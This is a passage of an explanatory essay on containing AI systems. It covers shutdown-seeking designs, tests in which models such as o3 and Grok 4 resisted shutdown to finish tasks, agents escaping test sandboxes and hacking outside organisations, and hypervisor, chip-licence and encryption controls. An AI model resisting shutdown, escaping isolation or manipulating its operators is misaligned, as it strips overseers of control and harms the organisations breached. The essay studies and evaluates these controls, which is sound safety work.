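A long-standing objection is that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by being as annoying or frightening as possible. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the developers could then redesign the obstacles and try again, having lost little. They suggest punishing misbehaviour with a slow shutdown that leaves the AI too little computing power to manipulate anyone, so that doing its work would be the quicker way to get shut down. Their reply seems reasonable if the AI is merely a nuisance, but less reassuring if its first attempt at frightening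 people does real harm.

In Conitzer's version, the AI's primary goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal is to do useful work. He imagines two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and an off-switch sits between them. A dangerous AI is expected to escape from the inner sandbox, find the switch and press it. One such switch could be a public web page that shuts the AI down when it visits, so gaining unrestricted internet access would end the run.

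Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety:

- every dangerous level of ability lies above a lower level that is enough to reach the switch;
- developers try an AI at that lower level before building a stronger one;
- that AI presses the switch immediately;
- the developers then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer admits these are strong assumptions. Developers might fail to foresee a dangerous ability and provide no way out for it. The last condition looks especially fragile, because a company whose product kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox. The AI might waste effort looking for the switch, though he thinks good design could limit this. It might also cause great damage on the way to shutting down, for instance by first creating other AIs to make sure it stayed off.

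His objection about dependence is the most relevant to containment. An AI might fail to reach the switch for years, then succeed after hospitals and companies had come to rely on it. Going back to an earlier model might not help if that model could also use whatever made the escape possible, such as a widely reported discovery. An ordinary kill switch at least lets people choose when to stop a system they depend on.

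Nobody has yet shown that developers can reliably give a large model this goal. Conitzer points out that a written instruction is only one influence on a language model's behaviour. A model trained always to finish its tasks might delay its own shutdown until it had completed its secondary task.

### Tests of current models

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported the first results of the best-known test in 2025. According to Thorstad's account of the fuller study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen leading models had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

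Those models had been told to finish a task, so the high rates are not surprising. The effect of instructions is more informative. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A clearer version of the instruction reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67 percent, while one that put shutdown above "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2 percent.

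Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* disputes what such results mean. The company's interpretability team rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. It counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's. Gemini complied 7 percent of the time under the original instructions and 84 percent when told in advance to allow a shutdown. Once the instructions explained that shutdown took priority and how to comply, Gemini complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace it. Under the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

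The team also moved the shutdown request to the end of the task, and all three models again complied every time. The team concluded that the resistance came from conflicting instructions and was little evidence of a survival drive. Gemini's written reasoning often included the idea that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind does not claim its wording would work everywhere, and it found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well.

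This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models, but weaker evidence against the coffee argument, which doesn't assume such a drive. As a reader pointed out in reply to the post, a model that avoids shutdown because its task is unfinished is doing roughly what Russell's robot would do. Clear instructions can evidently outweigh that reasoning in current models. But operators won't foresee every conflict when they write the instructions, and small changes in wording made a large difference.

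Palisade Research has since tested shutdown resistance in a language model controlling a robot dog with a physical shutdown button. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that, in simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

A much larger test followed in October 2026. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work. It tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 trials. Two of the collections, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, are standard software tests, and the third consists of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their operator.

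The models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent in the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent in any of the three. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench. These rates are far below Palisade's, but the tests differ too much to show that models have improved.

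The researchers also ran two smaller sets of trials. In one, models had no way to check a request. In the other, someone other than the operator had planted a false request in the material the model was reading, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model (on Terminal-Bench 2) | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
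| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's results look like sensible caution. It ignored many stop requests it couldn't verify, stopped for only one of the 32 planted ones, and always stopped on this benchmark when a signature was available. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost anyone, which would make it easy to sabotage. Operators who want a model to stop reliably and ignore false orders therefore need to provide signatures.

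A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a model will comply with a shutdown request. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3 treated a warning that it had nearly used up its budget as a reason to hurry, although the message told it to stop. Qwen's failures on Terminal-Bench were mostly different. It usually called the request suspicious but seldom checked the signature.

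Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test recorded only what the models stated they would do next, and that it blocked any further work on the benchmark tasks. It also couldn't detect an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown, because such an agent would score as fully compliant. The test didn't cover models with hidden goals of their own. Many models may also have recognised the benchmark trials as tests. Two other AI models judged the transcripts and rated these trials as very likely to be evaluations, though their ratings of the developers' sessions were less certain.

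A failure rate of 1 or 2 percent would be tolerable if a person could repeat the request or close the program, but much more serious if the system's compliance were the only safeguard.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a design that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. It builds on the hypervisor, a program that confines other software and controls its access to a computer's hardware. In an ordinary computer, the hypervisor and the software it confines share processors and memory, so information can leak between them. A capable AI might use these leaks to study its confinement and find a way out.

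Guillotine would run the hypervisor and the model on separate processor cores with separate memory. The model's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor could pause the model, read and change its memory, or cut power to its cores. To use a network, a disk or a graphics processor, the model would have to leave a request in shared memory, and the hypervisor would decide whether to carry it out. Chip-level off-switches and encrypted confinement are also meant to keep control out of the model's reach.

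The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model works through its monitored connections |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more |
| Severed | The model loses all its connections but stays on for inspection |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The cables are damaged, so staff must replace them before a restart |
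| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the machines and their supporting equipment |

Seven administrators would supervise the system. Any three could tighten the isolation, but loosening it would take five. An AI would have to win over five administrators either to gain more freedom or to prevent them from restricting it further. However, three mistaken or malicious administrators could shut down a useful service.

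A dead-man's switch would also take the system offline if either the hypervisor or the administrators' console stopped receiving the other's regular signals.

Guillotine is only a design, and Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or measurements of how much it would slow a model down. Some of the parts already exist, including small operating-system kernels that engineers have mathematically proved free of certain errors, and security devices that require several people to approve an action. But separating the processor cores would require new chips, and every request to a graphics processor would have to pass through the hypervisor. This could slow inference, because graphics processors do most of the computation. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would raise operating costs and want laws to require it for dangerous models.

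The design also leaves the hardest judgement, whether the model is misbehaving, to a separate program that Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box. A useful model has to send answers to someone, so it could still influence the people who read them. Even immolation would destroy only the copies in one building.

### The 2026 test-environment incidents

Several events in 2026 showed how the much simpler isolation developers actually use can fail. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

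Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. A configuration error in an outside company's test environment had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access.

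Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. In that case, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions. The model was not isolated from the internet, so the failure was in limiting what it did with its access.

Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing transcripts of earlier tests, when it was too late to stop the models. A fourth case emerged on September 9. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's AI-assisted search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and that a wider search of 481 million found no more. Anthropic missed this case despite having a record of it, which suggests that collecting more logs won't be enough to detect such behaviour. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,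 wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

These incidents are poor evidence about resistance to shutdown, because Anthropic's models, at least, were not defying an order to stop. They are more useful for judging whether a design like Guillotine would help. Its hypervisor would have had to approve every use of the network, giving a detector a chance to raise the alarm. But people would still have decided which connections to allow, and even if the hardware worked perfectly, someone could have repeated Anthropic's error by mistakenly allowing internet access. A simple check before a test that the machine can't reach an outside address would catch that kind of mistake. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the environment was meant to be isolated and the models found a way out.

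## Off-switches built into AI chips

An off-switch built into an AI chip would go wherever the chip goes, whereas the isolation that failed in those tests protected particular machines and could be undone by one wrong setting. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a circuit-level design for such a switch, which has not been built. The chip would work only while it had permission, which would expire unless the holder of a private key kept renewing it.

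Its main attraction is that nobody has to find the chip, which will stop even in a warehouse that no official has heard of.

### The licence cycle

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Every block performs some simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right. The blocks act independently, and each repeats the same cycle:

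1. Whenever the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it does none of its work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number intended for a single use. The chip gathers the nonces from all its blocks, and the chip's owner forwards them to the authoriser, the body that holds the private key.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a usage licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
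4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, and checks that the licence matches its nonce. If the licence passes, the allowance rises by a set amount.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops until another valid licence arrives.

Once blocks have stopped, the rest of the chip may still have power, but its calculations come out wrong.

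The nonce prevents an owner from saving an old licence and using it again. A date would prevent this only if the chip had a clock that the owner couldn't reset. The chip needs only the public key, so it holds no secret worth stealing.

The allowance disappears when a chip loses power. A smuggler has to unplug a chip to move it, so it arrives with no allowance. Deliberate power cuts would also be more effective, since a chip that lost power for even a second couldn't resume without fresh licences. Accidental outages would be worse for the same reason.

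Petrie chose a dead-man's switch because an "off" message can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown location, inside a shielded building with no internet connection. To limit accidental shutdowns, he suggests licences that last for days and can be renewed by satellite link or hand-carried storage device if the network fails. Because the chips would keep running until their licences expired, a cooperative operator could nearly always shut them down faster with its ordinary controls.

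### Counting transistors and random numbers

The largest part of a security block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that comes to 36,000, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. For comparison he uses Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator with 80 billion transistors. With 10,000 blocks on each chip,

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million, and 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%.

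Ansari (2026) considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against physical interference takes up extra space and power. But even blocks three times as large would occupy only 1.5 percent of the chip. The design work is probably the bigger obstacle. Petrie accepts that thousands of extra blocks could complicate a chip's layout, and that the leading chip designers would have to do much of the work.

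The second calculation concerns reuse. A nonce has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Petrie assumes that the authoriser has already issued about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce happens to match one of the old ones is then

36 × 10¹² ÷ 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

Petrie makes a small error in calculating the 36 trillion figure. He multiplies a million chips by 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day over five years, which gives 3.65 trillion. The larger total requires 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance is negligible either way. Even the chance that any two of the 36 trillion nonces ever match is only about two in a trillion.

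These figures assume that the numbers are truly random. A faulty generator could repeat numbers far more often, so Petrie would combine several sources of randomness and include some blocks that count their licences instead.

Under the same assumptions, the authoriser would have to produce 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second, to supply two licences daily for each of the ten thousand blocks on a million chips. A modest group of servers could do this, but every server that signs licences needs access to a key that can unlock chips. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in specialised secure devices and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock every chip.

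Each chip would also have to send its nonces out of the building. Petrie estimates the amount at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry that other data could leave by the same route. With 10,000 blocks and 16 bytes per nonce, the amount would be 160 kilobytes, which is still small.

### Who the switch is meant to stop

Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret billion-dollar project with hardware expertise, from unlocking in bulk the chips it already has. A more ambitious version would withstand a government doing the same thing openly. The blocks must also not give anyone a way to shut out legitimate users, leak data or alter calculations.

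Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs to find only one weakness. Thousands of separate blocks are supposed to reverse this, because an attacker has to get past them without damaging the work they do. If an attack succeeds on any given block 99 percent of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it succeeds on all of 1,000 blocks only about once in 23,000 attempts. But identical blocks have the same flaws, so a single design error could let an attacker defeat them all. Petrie therefore wants several kinds of block on each chip, some with signature methods that could resist a quantum computer and some that use no cryptography.

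With so many blocks, an honest owner's chip also has more ways to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a manufacturing fault, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a faulty one. Petrie expects chipmakers to manage this with the techniques they already use for other components.

The remaining weaknesses are design errors, physical interference with the chip, sabotage during design or manufacture, flaws in the cryptography, and theft or destruction of the licensing keys. Ansari considers sabotage the most serious threat from a government, since it could affect an entire production run, whereas tampering with thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive. Petrie's remedy is to audit the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

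Ansari argues that governments should not expect tamper-proof hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses a more realistic standard, which is that tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find. This is sensible for a treaty between states that allow inspections, but it doesn't help with a hidden group that inspectors never visit.

A more basic limit is that Petrie's stated goal is to protect against unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Training a frontier model takes at least that many, but running a finished one takes only a few GPUs, so an attacker who unlocked a handful of chips at enormous expense could still run stolen weights. The design therefore looks much better at preventing secret training than secret inference.

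A licence also permits a set amount of computation, whatever its purpose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were presumably running on chips that any authoriser would have licensed to OpenAI. Refusing to renew the licences would have eventually stopped the agents, along with everything else running on those chips. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences only for particular model weights or approved work, but he hasn't designed them. He also leaves open who should decide, though he mentions national regulators, treaty members and arrangements in which several parties hold the keys.

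### Firmware licences and guarantee processors

In earlier work, Petrie proposed a quicker way to build a licence check, using firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and security hardware that AI chips already have. The H100 has keys fused into it during manufacture and checks at startup that its firmware has a valid signature. Ansari describes a similar RAND scheme called Offline Licensing, in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them, is a commercial precedent for this scheme.

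Firmware licensing is vulnerable because it depends on one check in one place. Nvidia built the H100's protections to isolate cloud customers from each other, and they don't protect the chip against an owner who can physically tamper with it. The protections may be good enough for a cloud company that wants to obey the law.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would add a guarantee processor next to the AI chip and put both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could count the chip's operations, enforce time-limited licences and produce records for an outside inspector. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Guillotine also puts the controller on hardware that the model can't reach, but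 FlexHEG is meant mainly to constrain the chip's owner.

A single enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of tiny blocks spread over a chip, as Ansari points out, but it brings back the single point of failure that Petrie was trying to remove. Nobody has published an estimate of how much performance the chip would lose if all its traffic passed through another processor. The designers of FlexHEG, who include Petrie, are confident that some version is feasible, but they accept that early versions may be less secure and that a high standard of physical security could take several years to reach.

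### Slowing chips down gradually

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a full shutdown suits only a threat that is both certain and severe. It also stops harmless work on the same chip. They propose slowing the chip gradually instead, by restricting its access to memory. An AI on a slowed chip must either take longer to do the same work, which gives people more time to investigate, or switch to a weaker model, which is less dangerous.

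The researchers tested the idea in a detailed simulation of the A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, running typical calculations from language models. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a phase called decode. They varied the size and speed of the L2 cache, a store of fast memory that the whole chip shares.

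| Restriction | Effect on prefill | Effect on decode |
|---|---|---|
| Cache cut to one-eighth of its normal size | 80% slower | Almost none |
| Delay in reaching the cache increased eightfold | Almost none | 80% slower |

An operator who wanted to slow a whole conversation would therefore need both restrictions. Reducing the chip's clock speeds also worked, but affected other kinds of program more. The added circuits would be tiny, since they adapt mechanisms that chips already contain. After a change, the simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at a billion cycles a second.

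An 80 percent cut leaves the AI running at a fifth of its usual speed. OpenAI's models spent four days on the internet in July. If computing speed had been their only limit, throttling them from the start would have held them to what they did in roughly the first 19 hours. This would have helped, but an agent running that slowly can still do a lot of damage if nobody is watching.

Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, which makes their problem much easier than Petrie's. Their throttle must be triggered by a detector on the chip or a signed message from an authority. A chip that never receives the message runs at full speed, the same problem that led Petrie to a dead-man's switch. A designer could combine the two ideas by making the slow speed the default whenever a licence expires, as Offline Licensing would.

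| Design | What happens to the chip | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded security blocks | Stops when its allowance reaches zero | No single part to disable | Needs new chips; blocks may share a flaw |
| Firmware licensing | Slows to 1% when its licence expires | Uses existing security hardware | One check, with little protection against the owner |
| FlexHEG | Stops or restricts work according to rules | Can also report what the chip has done | Unknown performance cost; one enclosure to defend |
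| Gradual throttling | Slows by a chosen amount | Causes less disruption, so easier to use on weak evidence | Needs a trigger; tested only in simulation |

### How soon any of this could work

Ansari uses published research to rate how close each measure is to practical use. Some measures fall into more than one category, depending on the version.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records, suspension of cloud accounts, inspections, export controls |
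| Near-term | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Embedded off-switches, remote disablement, FlexHEG, counting operations on the chip |
| Speculative | Networking limits built into chips, training runs that need several parties' signatures |

The measures in the first row all rely on existing companies and officials, and none of them stops a chip whose location is unknown. Most of the measures that could are in the third row. Ansari notes that nobody has made a chip with either embedded blocks or FlexHEG, let alone tested one against physical attack. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and secret work by chipmakers or governments may be further along.

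The survey repeats an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If the work began at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks the opportunity could close as early as 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or around 2036 on optimistic ones. Governments can require new features now because very few companies make the most advanced chips. That leverage will weaken if China builds up its own industry or if developers learn to train large models across many scattered sites.

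Four years could be enough to replace most of the world's AI computing power, because the total is growing so fast that old chips soon become a small share of it. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. At that rate it would grow about 28-fold in four years, and chips made before the change would provide less than 4 percent of the total. This is encouraging for preventing the secret training of a frontier model, but less so for preventing inference, because millions of the old chips would still exist and a finished model needs only a few to run.

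### China, Nvidia and the Clipper chip

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, and to provide supporting documents. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that the American government would let it resume selling the H20 in China.

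Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. It replied more fully on August 5 in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which doesn't mention China and mainly addresses American policymakers. The post argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it creates a single point of failure. It lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that contain Nvidia's GPUs. It also rejects a comparison with the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use it. Nvidia instead compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

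The post's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip would have encrypted telephone calls, with two government agencies each holding half of a spare key that officials with legal authority could use to listen. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people wanted to buy a phone whose calls officials could decrypt, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

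Nvidia's comparison with Clipper is partly fair. Clipper and a chip licence both give an outsider power over equipment that someone else has bought, and both depend on keys that somebody must protect. Petrie's own list of risks supports Nvidia's point. Anyone who stole the licensing keys could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable the chips. Using thousands of blocks removes the single point of failure inside the chip, but the authoriser is still a single point of failure.

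The cases differ in other respects. Clipper threatened privacy because its spare keys unlocked people's conversations. A stolen licensing key would let a thief run chips without permission, but it wouldn't reveal anyone's data. Much of Nvidia's argument is about secret backdoors, whereas Petrie's switch would be public and open to audit. A law could also require licences for data-centre accelerators but not for the processors in hospital scanners.

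The disagreement over consent is harder to resolve. An emergency off-switch has to work even when the chip's owner doesn't want it to, so it cannot meet Nvidia's standard that users should control such features. Supporters of hardware controls have to argue that the risk from some AI systems justifies overriding the owner, as it does with other dangerous equipment.

Advocates have answered in two ways. Petrie and the designers of FlexHEG try to build a switch that is hard to abuse, with keys held by several parties and designs that outsiders can inspect. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund accepts much of Nvidia's position. It says it doesn't want backdoors or kill switches in chips either, and defends only checks on chips' location.

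Ansari considers politics the main objection to remote disablement. A few countries, above all the United States, make or control the most advanced chips, and the countries that import them have little reason to accept a switch that the United States controls. China's summons shows that even a suspicion can affect sales. Buyers who distrust American chips may turn to slower domestic ones, which would have no American switch. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the development of a rival's own industry.

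### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

China's regulator raised tracking and remote shutdown together, but they are separate functions. A location check shows roughly where a chip is and leaves it running wherever that is, while a kill switch stops the chip and may work without location data.

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can travel faster, so if the signal takes *t* milliseconds to go out and back, the chip must be within 150 × *t* kilometres of the landmark. A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A slow reply shows much less, because the chip may be distant or the network may be congested. The method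 can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't easily prove that a chip has gone somewhere else.

Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen landmark servers would be enough to verify chips' locations, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. Designers could combine this with an off-switch that disables any chip whose location nobody can verify. Some researchers call this region locking.

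The Chip Security Act, which Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in the House in May 2025, deals with where chips are located. Supporters want it because smugglers have been moving restricted American chips into China. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

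The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. The department would choose the mechanism, and could settle for inspections and paperwork without requiring trackers. Within the same year, it would also have to make companies report any evidence of tampering and any chip whose location the mechanism failed to confirm. The budget office expects the work to require the equivalent of ten full-time staff and cost $12 million through 2031, which is very little for supervising a worldwide trade.

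Rehman (2026), writing as a layperson in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds weaknesses in the committee's text. The text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. It allows a year for the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. For stronger mechanisms, the department would have two years to assess the options and up to two more to require any of them. If the bill became law in December 2026, they might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The department could keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, but wouldn't have to. Rehman is right to see this as a missed opportunity, since such a record would help officials find the hardware in an emergency.

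The bill's position on kill switches has changed. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an earlier version told the Commerce Department to assess further mechanisms, including ones that would slow a chip or shut it down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a newer clause. It provides that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing means making a chip work only in certain places.)

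This clause prevents the department from using this law to require kill switches. As quoted, it doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily, or Congress from requiring one in another law. The Action Fund overstates the clause's effect by saying it forbids kill switches.

Chipmakers opposed the bill even without a kill switch. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that they could damage trust in American chips. Nvidia is a member of the association but seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives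 had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in saying this, but his account agrees with Ansari's near-term rating for software location checks.

The committee's vote on March 26 was almost certainly a recorded vote of 42 to 0. Congress Docket's copy of the bill's official record and *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, both give that count. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote, which does not record individual votes.

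Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. A former White House official told them that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

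In the second week of December, the tracking requirements were close to becoming law, but Congress had not yet passed them. They would apply only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so they would not help stop an agent running in a data centre in Virginia. For chips overseas, officials could use the tracking to learn which country, and perhaps which company, to contact.

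## Running an AI under encryption

Chip licences limit which machines can run an AI. Other proposals would let the AI run but use homomorphic encryption to keep all its output unreadable until someone uses a key. In principle, a computer could run a dangerous AI without ever decrypting it, and the AI could not send anyone a meaningful signal.

### Multiplying encrypted numbers

RSA, a public-key system from the 1970s, shows the basic idea with small numbers. Suppose the public key is n = 33 and e = 3, and the private key is d = 7. RSA encrypts a number by raising it to the power of 3 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. It decrypts the result by raising it to the power of 7 and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33.

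| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 2 | 2³ = 8 | 8 |
| Encrypt 4 | 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31 | 31 |
| Multiply the encrypted numbers | 8 × 31 = 248 = 7 × 33 + 17 | 17 |
| Decrypt the product | 17⁷ = 410,338,673, which leaves a remainder of 8 | 8 |

The computer can multiply the encrypted values 8 and 31 without access to the private key or the original numbers, 2 and 4. The result decrypts to 8, which is 2 × 4.

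This toy version is insecure because anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Much larger numbers would fix this, but a given message would still always encrypt to the same number, just as 2 always becomes 8. An eavesdropper could therefore encrypt guesses with the public key until one matches. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) explains that a secure scheme needs many possible encryptions of each message and must choose among them at random. Real RSA software adds random padding to each message, which also stops the multiplication from working.

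The toy scheme can't add encrypted numbers, either. It encrypts 2 and 4 as 8 and 31, which add up to 39. Dividing 39 by 33 leaves a remainder of 6, which decrypts to 30 instead of the correct answer, 6. A neural network needs enormous numbers of both additions and multiplications.

### Gentry's fully homomorphic scheme

In 1978, three cryptographers suggested that an encryption scheme might allow any computation on encrypted data, but they couldn't find a secure one. Craig Gentry found the first secure scheme in 2009. He and three colleagues later developed a simpler one that uses only whole numbers, and he explains the principle with it.

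The private key is an odd number p. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the key holder picks a small random number, even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a random multiple of p. To decrypt, the key holder finds how far the result is from the nearest multiple of p and checks whether that distance is even or odd. Gentry calls this distance noise.

Suppose p is 101 (again far too small to be secure). One encryption of 1 is 7 × 101 + 3 = 710, and another is 4 × 101 + 5 = 409. Their product is 290,390, which is 15 more than a multiple of 101. Since 15 is odd, the product decrypts to 1, the correct value of 1 × 1. Their sum is 1,119, which is 8 more than a multiple of 101 and so decrypts to 0. That is also correct, because the scheme only tracks whether a total is odd or even. Any computation can be broken down into these two operations.

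However, the noise grows with each step. Multiplying the product by 409 again would raise the noise from 15 to 75. The nearest multiple of 101 would then be the next one up, 26 away. Since 26 is even, 1 × 1 × 1 would decrypt to 0 instead of 1.

Gentry's main advance, which he calls bootstrapping, reduces the noise without revealing the message. Decryption removes noise, so the computer decrypts the message inside a second layer of encryption, using an encrypted copy of the private key. The result is the same message, still encrypted, with less noise. Gentry compares this to making jewellery in a locked glovebox whose gloves stiffen after a minute. The worker puts the box inside a second glovebox that already contains the first one's key, opens it there and carries on. Repeated bootstrapping allows a computation of any length.

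The computer also has to process every input, because skipping some would reveal that they didn't matter, and its operators have to fix the size of the output in advance. An AI running under encryption therefore can't work longer or write more than its operators planned.

### Christiano's box

Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using Gentry's discovery to confine an AI that might be hostile and far more intelligent than its operators. Disconnecting its computer from every network might not be enough, because computation gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. In Christiano's design:

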